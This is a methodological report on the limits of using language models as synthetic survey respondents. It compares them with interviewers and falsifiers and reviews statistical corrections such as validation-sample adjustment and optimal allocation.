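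*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", including current reasoning models. Changing the model can therefore reverse the bias, whereas acquiescence consistently pushes human answers towards agreement.

### Similar effects with different causes

Even when a model shifts in the same direction as people, the cause may be different. Telephone respondents may choose the last option because they remember it best or don't want to think any longer. A model might choose it because the last option was correct slightly more often than the others in the multiple-choice questions used to train it.

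Language models can also show social desirability bias. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-question personality test and varied how many questions they asked. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98, toward answers that make a better impression. People give such answers partly because someone else will hear them. In a model, the cause may be post-training, which rewards responses that people rate highly. If so, telling a model that its answers are anonymous might not reduce the bias as privacy does in people.

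Question-order effects are a more precise example. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when that question came first, and 57% did when it followed a question about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second. The share of people who rated the two men differently was nearly the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Researchers have found the same near-equality in 72 datasets, mostly from national surveys. It is predicted by a model of judgment that uses the mathematics of quantum theory.

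A much simpler process can also produce it. Suppose each respondent repeats the first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answers the second question independently. If the shares saying yes in first place are *a* and *b*, the share giving different answers is

(1 − *r*) × [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

which is the same in both orders. With *r* = 0.4, Clinton's figure rises from 50% to 57.2% in second place and Gore's falls from 68% to 60.8%, almost exactly as in the poll. But this process would have 30% of people rating the two men differently, well above the real 22%. It also predicts larger order effects when the two first-place figures are further apart, and human data do not show this. The order effects and the near-equality alone could not have ruled it out.

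Kang tried the same comparison on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The model was almost certain of its answers to 17 of 18 question pairs without a persona and 7 of 8 with one, so the data varied too little to show how it reached those answers. Changing which letter stood for "yes" also altered some results.

Researchers could separate limited effort from label and training effects by varying the option letters, the difficulty of the question and the persona's education together. In Gallup's experiments, difficult questions strengthened the preference for the last option far more among people with no college education than among others. If a model's preference follows the letters, or is equally strong for all personas and questions, limited effort is a poor explanation. Asking the model to choose between labelled options with no content would show how much of the preference exists without a question.

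A model that reproduced the human pattern could still have learned it from text about people with different levels of education. Researchers could test the suspected cause directly by training two copies of a small model on the same multiple-choice questions. The correct answer would appear equally often in every position for one copy and usually last for the other. If only the second copy favoured the last option in surveys, the position of correct answers in training would be enough to cause the effect.

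### Can synthetic respondents test a questionnaire?

Survey organisations usually test new questions on a small group of people before the main survey. Synthetic respondents could make this cheaper, even if their answers are not accurate enough to replace the survey. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this idea in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, using the Baltimore Area Survey, an annual survey of the city and the surrounding county.

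The researchers had GPT-4.1 play each of the 1,271 people who took part in the 2025 survey, using their demographic details and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. The researchers publicly registered their predictions and methods on July 8, 2026, before anyone had answered that survey, so the model could not have memorised the results. Later, 1,161 people answered the same 22 questions.

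A questionnaire designer with limited space mainly needs to know which questions are more useful, for example because people's answers to them differ. The researchers therefore ranked the questions by their average answer, by how much the answers varied and by the gaps between groups. The table compares the synthetic rankings with the human ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Comparing two random halves of the human sample shows how much of the disagreement could come from chance.

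| Ranking of the questions by | Synthetic and human answers | Two halves of the human sample | Prediction supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Variation in the answers | 0.31 | 0.92 | No |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Gap between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 | Yes |
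| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | No |

Four of the six predictions succeeded. The model's correlation for the average answers was 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical methods based on the 2025 answers. Ten of the questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, but excluding them raised the model's correlation to 0.80. The estimate of 0.71 is imprecise because there were only 22 questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

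The model correctly predicted which group would give the higher answer on 86% of questions for city and county residents, 86% for Black and white residents, 71% for employment, and 52% for ideology, which is no better than guessing. Conservatives and liberals differed little on these mostly local questions, so it was hard to predict which group would answer higher, but chance variation in the human sample does not fully explain the model's poor result.

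The failure on variation matters more for choosing questions, because a designer wants to drop those that nearly everyone answers alike, and synthetic answers can make a good question look like one of them. Among the synthetic respondents, 85% said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% in the real survey, and all said they never cycled. Only 4% said they knew nothing about the Homeland neighbourhood, compared with 56% of real residents, so a designer relying on synthetic answers might leave out a "don't know" option that more than half of real respondents need.

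Bafna and colleagues did not test whether people would understand the questions or how a different wording would change the answers. Researchers often try out a questionnaire to learn these things, which depend on reactions that earlier experiments found to be unreliable in models. The same design could test them. Before a survey that includes a split-ballot experiment, researchers could register the model's answers to both wordings, then compare the predicted gap with the gap among people.

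## Where does the comparison with interviewers mislead?

Kish's model adds an interviewer's shift to an answer that otherwise comes from the respondent. In the Baltimore test, each synthetic respondent had a real counterpart who gave such an answer. Most synthetic respondents have no counterpart, so there is no such answer to shift. The comparison also assumes that respondents react to the interviewer and that interviewers come from a larger workforce, and neither assumption easily applies to language models.

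### A persona has no answer of its own

Suppose a persona describes a 45-year-old woman who goes to church weekly and votes Republican, and 60% of the real women who fit this description support a policy. A model's answers can be right or wrong only as a percentage across many such personas, because the 60% is a fact about these women as a group.

A digital twin's answer has a true value, which is the answer of the person it imitates, but the persona leaves most of that answer undetermined. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the study based on the European Social Survey, the 31 characteristics in each persona predicted only 19% of the variation in people's answers. When a twin answers wrongly, the model may have misjudged the description, or the description may have lacked relevant information that an interviewer could get by asking the respondent.

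Some classical methods therefore measure something else when a model answers instead of a person. Repeating a question shows how stable a person's answer is, but with a persona it shows only how random the model's output is. West and Olson could check each reported marriage against a divorce record, but a persona has no marital history and so no record to check.

People may have no fixed true value either, if they construct their attitudes on the spot. This narrows the difference between people and models but doesn't remove it, because someone with mixed feelings about a candidate still votes or stays at home, and researchers can compare polls with elections. A better defence of the comparison is that researchers can calculate ρ without true values. Kish's calculation uses only the differences between interviewers' results, and researchers can calculate the same differences between models.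 The comparison therefore holds for the variance between models, but researchers cannot use it to measure how far a single synthetic answer is from the truth.

### Social reactions

In Detroit, black respondents expressed more trust in white people when the interviewer was white. Such an effect requires a respondent who notices the interviewer and adjusts her answer. A model generates the persona's whole answer, with no private opinion behind it. Politeness and embarrassment help survey researchers predict the direction of an interviewer effect, but they may not predict which way a model's answers shift.

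*Answering the persona, not the person* gives mixed evidence. The two models differed from people in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, often towards more respectable answers. The synthetic answers showed more interest in politics, for example, and a greater sense of responsibility for reducing climate change. But the synthetic answers on life satisfaction hardly differed from the human ones, although people tend to report more satisfaction to an interviewer than on the web. This exception is weak evidence, because the European Social Survey wrote its questions for interviewers to ask, so the human answers may already overstate satisfaction.

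Models can also respond to cues in the text, as the personality tests by Salecha and colleagues showed. Researchers could test for a social effect by stating in the prompt who is asking, much as Crespi varied the sponsor. If the answers changed, the model might be reproducing how real people respond to that interviewer, which would make it more accurate, or it might be shifting every answer regardless of the persona. To tell which, researchers could compare the model's answers with the Detroit results. A model that reproduced those results would change black personas' answers about trust in white people but not their complaints about street cleaning.

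### What are the models a sample of?

Survey statisticians treat the interviewers on a survey as a sample from a larger workforce. The value of ρ then indicates how much the results would have varied if the agency had sent other interviewers. It is unclear what larger group the available language models represent. That group could be every model on sale, every model that developers might have trained, or the models in use, weighted by their number of users.

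The average depends on which models are counted. Suppose three models put support for a policy at 40%, 50% and 60%, for an average of 50%. The developer of the third model then releases two slightly modified versions, which also answer 60%. The average of all five is 54%, even though the new versions add no information about the public. Interviewers trained by the same supervisor may share habits, but a language model can be a modified copy of another, as Solar is of Llama 2.

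Survey agencies do not draw their interviewers at random either. They hire people who are available and willing to do the work, and statisticians still find ρ useful. A researcher can also avoid the problem by listing the models she could have used, such as all those one service offered in a given month, and running every one. The spread of their results shows how much her findings depended on her choice from that list. Measuring this spread requires no assumption about a wider population, but the result cannot be extended to models released later.

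### Over-determined answers

Language models, unlike an interviewer who shifts every answer equally, also change the differences between respondents.

*Answering the persona, not the person* gave language models each participant's country, nine facts about the person's life, such as age and health, and the person's own ratings of 21 values, such as following rules or caring for nature. It used the same type of regression to predict the answers of the participants, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini from these characteristics, and tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fitting. The characteristics predicted 19% of the variation in people's answers, 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The paper calls this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines synthetic answers much more strongly than it determines the answers of the people it describes.

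The table splits the variance of the answers into two parts, each divided by the variance among people. The figures are averages over the 15 questions, so their ratios do not exactly match the percentages above.

| Variance of the answers | People | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not predicted | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 |

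A model that always gave the answer expected from real people with the same characteristics would have 0.19 in the first row and 0 in the second. Both models leave out most of the disagreement among people who fit the same description, and they exaggerate the variance between descriptions by a factor of 2.4 to 3.2. These two errors partly cancel in the total.

Much of the excess comes from characteristics that resemble the question. Among people, the best predictor of support for reducing income differences was country of residence, which accounted for 36% of the predictable variation, while belief in equal treatment accounted for 14%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67%. Placing the list of values immediately before the question in every prompt may have strengthened this pattern.

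The over-determination did not depend on a few characteristics alone. Withholding the three most influential ones for each question roughly halved the variation that the persona explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, to 0.23. The remaining 28 characteristics still explained more variation in the model's answers than all 31 explain in people's answers.

People's answers also contain random error, which makes them harder to predict, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. On a typical question, more than three quarters of the variation in people's answers would have to be error for their underlying views to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini's answers.

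The researchers also estimated how many independent patterns the answers to the 15 questions contained. They found nearly ten for people and about five for each model, although the model received each question separately, with no record of earlier answers. This is partly the same finding as before, because removing individual disagreement makes the answers to different questions more closely related. Even a perfect set of expected answers would therefore contain fewer patterns than people's real answers.

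### Too similar and too different at once

Variance compression means that synthetic answers differ less from one another than the answers of comparable people do. It can occur together with the exaggerated group differences found in studies such as *When Synthetic Users Fail*, although the two seem to conflict. For example, five people in each of two groups answer a question on a five-point scale, and a model answers as each of them.

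| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in group A | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Answers in group B | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 |
| Gap between the group averages | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Variance within the groups | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| Variance between the groups | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Total variance | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Share of the variance between the groups | 13% | 80% |

The model doubles the gap between the groups, yet its answers vary less overall, because it removes most of the disagreement within each group. The average of all ten answers is 3.0 in both columns. Adding random noise to the model's answers could restore the total variance, but the gap would still be twice its real size.

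Total variance does not always fall. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions in the European study, and GPT-5-mini's did on two. On whether most people can be trusted, Gemini gave its most common answer 43% of the time, while people gave theirs 19% of the time. Even so, the part of Gemini's variance that the persona predicted was larger than the entire variance among people. A researcher who checks only the spread of the answers could therefore miss both errors.

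### People without a synthetic counterpart

Even realistic percentages on every question do not guarantee realistic respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole sets of answers instead. They took 100 questions from each of two US surveys, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies, and had six language models answer them as members of particular groups, such as women in their thirties. The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers across all the questions. For each real person, the researchers found the nearest synthetic respondent and the nearest other person in the same group, then calculated

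respondent coverage gap = distance to nearest synthetic respondent / distance to nearest other person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, meaning 95% of the people in the group have a nearest neighbour at least that close. The measure therefore depends mostly on people who are hard to match. A value of 1 means the synthetic respondents represent the group as well as another sample of real people would.

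| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical baseline with correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Separate random draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, percentages corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |

The third row comes from a program that draws each answer separately, using the percentages among real people. It can produce someone who is devout on one question and an atheist on the next, but all six models did worse than the program in the main test. The program had an advantage because it used the answers of the people in the comparison. When the researchers gave the models a similar advantage by correcting their percentages on every question, the models beat the program but still did worse than the baseline that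 also reproduces the correlations between questions.

The synthetic respondents from Llama 3.3 70B stayed close to common types of people, so other types had no match among them. On the election survey, Qwen3.5 9B often produced combinations of answers unusually far from those of any real person. An interviewer who shifts people's answers causes neither problem, because each of her questionnaires still comes from a different person.

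Generating more respondents improved scores only slowly. Three models still scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on a selection of groups from the World Values Survey when they produced 10,000 respondents for every 100 real people. Kumagae and Kaneko roughly project that reaching a score of 1 would take at least 500,000. Including all of a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt improved every model, but none beat the baseline with correlations.

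A coverage gap matters little for a poll that reports only percentages, but it matters a great deal for a researcher looking for people with unusual combinations of views, such as religious voters who support abortion rights.

### Interviewers who invent their interviews

An interviewer who fills in questionnaires without visiting anyone does much the same as a language model answering as a synthetic respondent. She may know a few facts about the respondent, and she invents the rest. *How Interviewer Effects Differ in Real and Falsified Survey Data* (Landrock, 2017) describes an experiment that closely resembles a synthetic survey. At a German university, 78 students conducted 710 real interviews with other students, then invented another 710 from short descriptions of people whom someone else had interviewed. One description was of a 20-year-old woman who was training to be a teacher and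 lived with her parents or relatives in a village.

The table compares the two sets of interviews. The last column, calculated from Landrock's variance estimates, gives the standard deviation of the invented answers divided by that of the real ones.

| Topic | ρ, real interviews | ρ, invented interviews | Relative spread of invented answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
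| Political participation | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Pessimism about society | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.06 |
| Days of healthy eating | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The person filling in the questionnaire affected the answers far more when there was no respondent. The ρ of about 0.2 for invented interviews is closer to the 0.33 for language models that scored company transcripts than to the values typical of interviewers. By the design effect formula, any number of interviews invented by one person is worth at most about 1/0.2 = 5 interviews invented by different people. Landrock thinks the effect may have been unusually small because the students invented people whose lives resembled their own.

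The falsifiers' own answers also influenced the invented ones on all four topics. For each extra day a week on which a falsifier ate healthily, the invented respondents did so on 0.16 more days, after adjusting for other characteristics. A language model has no eating habits to draw on, but it does have a usual answer when it is given no persona. Researchers could test whether its answers as different personas lean towards that usual answer.

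Studies of real fraud also find a narrower spread of answers. Walzenbach (2021), in *Do Falsifiers Leave Traces?*, examined 44 interviews that interviewers admitted inventing for a German survey about fair earnings. Real respondents chose an end of a seven-point scale for 34% of their answers, compared with 13% in the invented interviews. The standard deviation of answers on this scale within an interview averaged 1.94 in real interviews and 1.51 in invented ones. The models that played Lithuanian employees also avoided the ends of the scale, and the answers they gave for each employee were too similar to one another.

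Other research on falsified interviews has had more mixed results. Menold and Kemper (2014), in *How Do Real and Falsified Data Differ?*, found in two experiments that most indicators based on response patterns could help separate real from falsified data. According to Walzenbach, however, their results on extreme answers were inconsistent. Schnell (1991), in *Der Einfluß gefälschter Interviews auf Survey-Ergebnisse*, had 22 people invent ten interviews each. The answers were more consistent than real ones but otherwise differed little from them. Landrock cites further work, including a 1990 study by Reuband, in which real and invented answers to individual questions had similar distributions. People can evidently guess quite well how others answer, at least on average.

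Falsifiers rely less on stereotypes than one might expect. Güllner and Porst (2012), in *Identifikation von Fälschungen in Surveys*, asked 16 people how they had invented 111 interviews from a dozen facts about each respondent, such as age, education and party preference. Most had imagined a specific person, often with abilities and a daily routine, and purely stereotyped respondents were rare. One falsifier first decided whether the person was satisfied with life and worked from there. Such a decision affects many answers at once, which may explain why Schnell's invented interviews were so consistent.

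Human falsifiers and language models seem to differ most in how they connect attitudes with demographic characteristics. *Unterschiede in der Kovarianzstruktur zwischen realen Surveydaten und Teilfälschungen* (Trofimow, Menold and Hoffmeyer-Zlotnik, 2012) compared 105 real interviews with versions that other people had invented from twelve facts. The falsifiers overstated the connection between attitudes and behaviour but understated the connection between attitudes and a demographic characteristic. Models usually overstate such demographic connections. This is probably because falsifiers imagine details that do not follow from the description, while models add very little to it.

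### Deception and disclosure

Survey researchers define interviewer fraud as an intentional departure from the interviewer's instructions. A researcher who generates answers with a language model deceives nobody if they tell readers that no people answered. But a firm that sold those answers as if they came from interviews with 1,000 people would be committing fraud in the ordinary sense. Esomar, a market research association, issued guidance in 2025 to help buyers evaluate synthetic data.

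The difference in motive also affects the data. Some patterns in invented interviews come from a wish to save time or avoid suspicion. In Walzenbach's survey, 23% of the invented interviews skipped all 20 questions that certain answers made unnecessary, compared with 8% of the real ones. A model gains nothing from a shorter questionnaire, and if its answers avoid the ends of a scale, the reason must be something else. A method designed to catch cheating interviewers may therefore not detect a poor synthetic sample.

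Disclosing that answers are synthetic does not make them more accurate. Synthetic surveys also differ from interviewer fabrication in scale. Schnell calculated that his invented interviews would have had a negligible effect if they had accounted for 5% of a dataset, whereas in a fully synthetic survey all the interviews are invented.

### What the comparison with interviewers is good for

The comparison with falsifiers describes more accurately how synthetic answers arise than the comparison with interviewers, but it gives researchers less guidance on what to do with those answers. Survey organisations delete invented interviews when they find them, as the organisers of the earnings survey did, but a researcher who has decided to use a model needs to know how much the answers depend on the choice of model.

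Treating the model as an interviewer leads researchers to three useful habits. They report the model's release and settings, because these are part of the instrument. They repeat the survey with other models, and they widen the margin of error to allow for the differences they find, much as survey statisticians do with the design effect.

Suppose five models answer as the same 1,000 personas, and their estimates of support for a policy are 44%, 48%, 50%, 53% and 60%. A researcher who used only the first model would report 44% with a margin of error of about 3 points. The five estimates have a standard deviation of 6 points, so a margin that allows for the choice of model would be about 12 points. But if 65% of the public supports the policy, even the wider interval of 32% to 56% misses the true figure, because all five estimates are too low.

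## Which remedies from survey research work on synthetic respondents?

Some classical remedies work better on language models than on people. To measure interviewer variance, survey organisations assign respondents to interviewers at random, because few people would repeat an interview with several interviewers, and those who did would remember their earlier answers. A researcher can also assign personas to models at random, but she can instead have every model answer as every persona, because a model starts each interview with no memory of the last one.

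### Every model answers as every persona

Statisticians call this a crossed design. It splits the variance of the answers into four parts:

total variance = personas + models + combinations + runs

The first three parts are the ones Boustanifar and Mansouri measured for company transcripts, with personas in place of texts. "Combinations" therefore means that models react differently to particular personas. The fourth part is random variation between repeated runs. As before, ρ is the models' part divided by the total.

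In this invented example, three models answer one question on a five-point scale as four personas.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Persona 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Persona 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Persona 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Two of the models' averages are 1 point from the overall average of 3. The mean square for models is 4 × (1² + 0² + 1²)/2 = 4, where the first 4 is the number of personas and the 2 is the number of models minus one. If each model shifted every persona's answer by a fixed amount, the table's averages would predict every answer exactly. Four answers differ from that prediction by 1 point each, which gives a mean square of 4/6, or 0.67, for persona-model combinations and variation between runs together. The variance between models is then (4 − 0.67)/4 = 0.83. The same calculation gives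 0.44 for personas, so ρ is 0.83/1.94, or 0.43. Running every model twice on each persona would separate the effect of the combinations from random variation between runs.

With random assignment, the 12 answers would come from 12 different personas, and differences between personas would add noise to the comparison between models. To compare two models with the same precision, the researcher would need about 1.7 times as many answers from each, but she would cover more personas for the same money.

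Hou and Wang propose varying the model release, the detail in the persona and the method of obtaining answers in every combination. Two options for each make eight versions of the survey, which could show, for example, that a longer persona improves one release and not the other. They also give a rule for repeated runs:

best number of runs per persona = √[(run variance × cost of a new persona) / (persona variance × cost of another run)]

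If personas vary four times as much as runs do, a second run per persona is worthwhile only when a new persona costs more than eight times as much as another run. Personas taken from an existing survey cost almost nothing, so one run each is usually enough to estimate an average.

The number of models limits how precisely a crossed design can estimate the variation between them. With five models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between models runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even if the models are a random sample from a normal distribution. With 20 models it runs from about 0.8 to 1.5 times, and adding personas does not narrow either interval.

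### Averaging, weighting and subtracting

A researcher can average several models' answers, but this doesn't remove the error they share. In the test by Bang and colleagues, 16 models together were worth hardly more respondents than the best model alone.

Averaging a synthetic estimate with a real survey can give a less accurate result than using the survey alone. The usual rule weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. In an example from Hou and Wang, a survey of 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, and a synthetic estimate has a standard error of 1 point but a bias of 10. The usual rule gives the synthetic estimate 96% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a typical error of 9.7 points, nearly twice that of the survey alone. When the bias is taken into account, the best weight for the synthetic estimate is 20%, which reduces the typical error to 4.5 points.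 But the researcher needs to know the size of the bias to find that weight, and if she also knew its direction, she could subtract it.

Pollsters routinely weight their samples so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Weighting corrects errors of representation but not errors in a model's answers, so it may make a synthetic estimate worse. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, and 30% of the first and 70% of the second support a policy. A model overstates support by 10 points in both groups, and 70% of the personas belong to the first group. The unweighted estimate is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 80% = 52%, close to the true 50%. Weighting raises it to 60%. The researcher should still weight the personas, since the unweighted estimate was close only because having too many personas from the first group happened to offset most of the model's overstatement.

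Another standard precaution in survey research is to rely on differences instead of levels. With synthetic respondents, this is risky for differences between groups, which models often exaggerate. The evidence is mixed for survey experiments, which compare people who received different information or wording. Hou and Wang compared GPT-4's estimates with human results for 2,256 effects from two public collections. GPT-4's effect was larger than the human one in 68% of comparisons from psychology and management experiments, but in only 53% of those from American survey experiments, close to the 50% expected by chance. A researcher therefore needs some human results to know whether synthetic differences are reliable in her kind of study.

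### Correction with a validation sample

Survey statisticians have long combined cheap predictions for a whole population with careful measurements of a few of its members. A recent version, prediction-powered inference, suits synthetic respondents well. The researcher puts the question to a random sample of real people, has the model answer as each of them, and uses the average gap to correct the full synthetic sample:

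estimate = average of all synthetic answers + average of (human − synthetic) in the validation sample

Suppose 62% of 10,000 personas support a policy. In a validation sample of 200 people, 51% support it, but 60% of their synthetic copies do. The corrected estimate is 0.62 + (0.51 − 0.60) = 0.53.

In theory this correction removes the model's bias, however large, as long as the validation sample represents the same population as the personas. If the model overstates support by 9 points among the volunteers in that sample and by 4 points among everyone else, the correction will be too large.

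Removing the bias has a price in random error:

standard error² = variance of the differences / number of people + variance of synthetic answers / number of personas

The standard error is 0.032 if the differences between people's answers and their copies' answers have a variance of 0.20, and 0.039 if the variance is 0.30. Using only the 200 people's answers, the standard error is 0.035, so adding the synthetic answers can make the estimate less precise.

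For a yes/no question, the variance of the differences is roughly the share of people whose copy gives the wrong answer. The correction therefore helps only if the copies match at least about 75% of people when opinion divides about evenly, and about 91% when it divides 90 to 10. In the study by Shor and colleagues, models matched 67% to 71% of people's answers to policy questions.

Multiplying every synthetic answer by a weight between 0 and 1 before applying the formula avoids most of the damage. A weight of 0 leaves out the synthetic answers, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. The best weight is the covariance between people's answers and their copies' answers, divided by the variance of the copies' answers. The table shows this method applied to the same example.

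| Variance of the differences | Weight | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 200 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.530 | 0.032 | 244 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.522 | 0.029 | 305 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.530 | 0.039 | 164 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.518 | 0.033 | 235 |

Researchers sometimes use a validation sample as a pass/fail test instead, and trust the synthetic answers if they do not differ significantly from the human ones. A small sample makes this test easy to pass. Hou and Wang recommend setting a tolerance in advance and accepting the model only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside it. With a tolerance of 5 points and a variance of 0.20, this test would need about 685 people to give even an unbiased model an 80% chance of passing. Those people's answers alone would measure opinion with a standard error of about 2 points, so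 the researcher would have little need for the model on that question.

### Why the gains are small

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, explain why an accurate model can be useless for this correction. A model that gives every respondent the true population average is perfectly accurate about the population, but its answers do not vary, so they contain no information about who differs from whom. A model that overstates every person's answer by exactly 2 points is inaccurate, yet a validation sample corrects it completely. With the best weight, the variance that remains is normally

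variance of people's answers × (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers.

Gemini's correlation of 0.28 in the European Social Survey experiment would make a validation sample as informative as one about 8% larger. The maximum correlation, for someone who knew the expected answer for every persona, is 0.44, which would raise the gain to about 24%. A better model could not exceed that limit without more information about each person. Hou and Wang cite a study by Park and colleagues in which adding interviews and earlier survey answers to demographic personas raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.8%, compared with 79.5% for people answering the same questions again. But a long interview costs much more than one extra survey question.

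An ordinary regression on the same personal characteristics could come close to the 24% if it were fitted to data from enough people. Comparing the language model with a human-only average therefore makes it look more useful than it is. Hou and Wang recommend comparing it with a conventional statistical adjustment that uses the same information and budget.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the correction on 68 questions, mostly from behavioural economics, that about 2,000 Americans and their GPT-4o twins had answered. At full weight, it increased the variance for 37 questions, left it essentially unchanged for 21 and reduced it for only ten. The average variance rose from 0.110 to 0.123. The best weight was zero for 26 of the questions, and for 40 of the 133 questions in a second test, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large US election survey. Four questions in the first test were about anchoring,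 the tendency to be swayed by an arbitrary number. For these, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 79%, among the highest for any type of question, but the average best weight was 0.01.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also compared several ways of generating the answers, using four inexpensive models and three questions, about food intake, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, each method's average error was between 35% and 86% of the true value, compared with 24% for simple baselines that used no language model. Correction with answers from 100 real people and the best weights reduced the average error to between 3% and 5%. Some of the remaining error is probably chance, because the measure counts any distance from the true value.

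The gains in precision were modest. Full-weight correction reduced the effective sample size by 32% to 43% on average, depending on the method. The best weights increased it by 1% to 7%, and by 14% in the most successful case, which used personas based on people's earlier answers about food. These weights were low, averaging about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 for the three questions.

Applying one correction to the whole population can also increase the error for a group. For food intake, it reduced the error from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Correcting each group separately would avoid this but requires enough people in every group. With a variance of 0.20 and 20 young men in the validation sample, their standard error would be 10 points.

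Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the model further and correcting its results. The error was smallest when 200 went to training and 800 to correction. However, a researcher who needs only a single average could average all 1,000 answers directly. To match that precision, the 800 answers used for correction would need a 25% gain in effective sample size, and no method in the study gained that much. Training makes more sense when the researcher will reuse the model for many later questions.

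### Where to spend the interviews

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that a survey should take larger samples where answers vary more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan apply his rule to the variance that remains after correction. If all questions are equally important and cost the same, the number of people asked each question should be proportional to the square root of its remaining variance.

For example, suppose a researcher can collect a total of 300 answers to two questions with remaining variances of 0.04 and 0.16. With 150 answers to each, the two squared standard errors add up to 0.00133. Under the rule, the answers are divided in proportion to the square roots of the variances, 0.2 and 0.4, so the first question gets 100 answers and the second gets 200. This lowers the sum by 10%, to 0.00120.

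The remaining variance of a new question is unknown before anyone answers it, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a statistical model on older questions to predict it from the wording. Correction alone reduced the average squared error by 3.6% in the first test and 1.5% in the second. Adding the new allocation increased the reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%.

Much of that improvement may not come from synthetic respondents. In the first test, the best weights removed only about 4% of the variance on average, so the remaining variance was usually close to the variance of people's answers, which Neyman's original rule uses. Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their method still did better than Neyman's. Their method also requires different numbers of people for different questions, whereas in many surveys everyone answers every question.

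### Questions that nobody has answered

A researcher with no human answers to a question cannot correct the synthetic result but can widen its margin of error. The usual margin does not account for the model's bias. If true support is 45% and a model's answers average 50%, Hou and Wang calculate that a 95% interval contains the true figure 81% of the time with 100 synthetic answers and 11% of the time with 1,000.

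Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose limiting the number of synthetic answers used to calculate a confidence interval for a new question. They start with similar questions that people have already answered. For each one, they calculate an interval from the first few synthetic answers and check whether it contains the human result. They repeat this with more answers, which narrows the intervals, until too many of them miss the human result. They then calculate the interval for the new question using the largest number of answers before that point.

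After an adjustment for the method's extra-wide intervals, this number estimates how many human respondents would be as informative as the model. On 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o had the highest estimate of the eight models, about 58 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes/no question near 50%. When the models predicted whether pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly, the estimate for all eight was about 20 people or fewer. Some of the published Pew results may have been in the models' training data, so 58 could be too high for new questions.

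The method's guarantee applies to the average over many questions of the same kind, and Hou and Wang show that it may mean little for a particular question. If intervals contain the truth 99% of the time for 90% of questions and 59% of the time for the other 10%, the average is still 95%. The guarantee also assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it is about a recent political controversy.

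### Settings chosen after seeing the results

How far a correction can be trusted depends on the choices behind it. If a researcher has three options for each of four choices, such as the model and the prompt format, she can run 81 versions of her survey. If their results vary independently with a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest will typically be nearly 30 points apart. She could therefore find support for many conclusions without fabricating any answers.

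*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* shows that the choice of settings can determine whether a well-known result replicates. It repeats the test from "Out of One, Many" in which GPT-3 predicted one of a person's survey answers from their other answers. The best combinations of settings reproduced the relationships between people's answers fairly well. Other plausible combinations did much worse, and some failed to produce a usable set of answers.

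A researcher also can't find the best settings once and use them for everything. The combinations of settings that ranked respondents accurately were not generally the ones that reproduced the spread of answers or the correlations between scales. Settings chosen because they match a known percentage may therefore be poor for studying how two attitudes are related.

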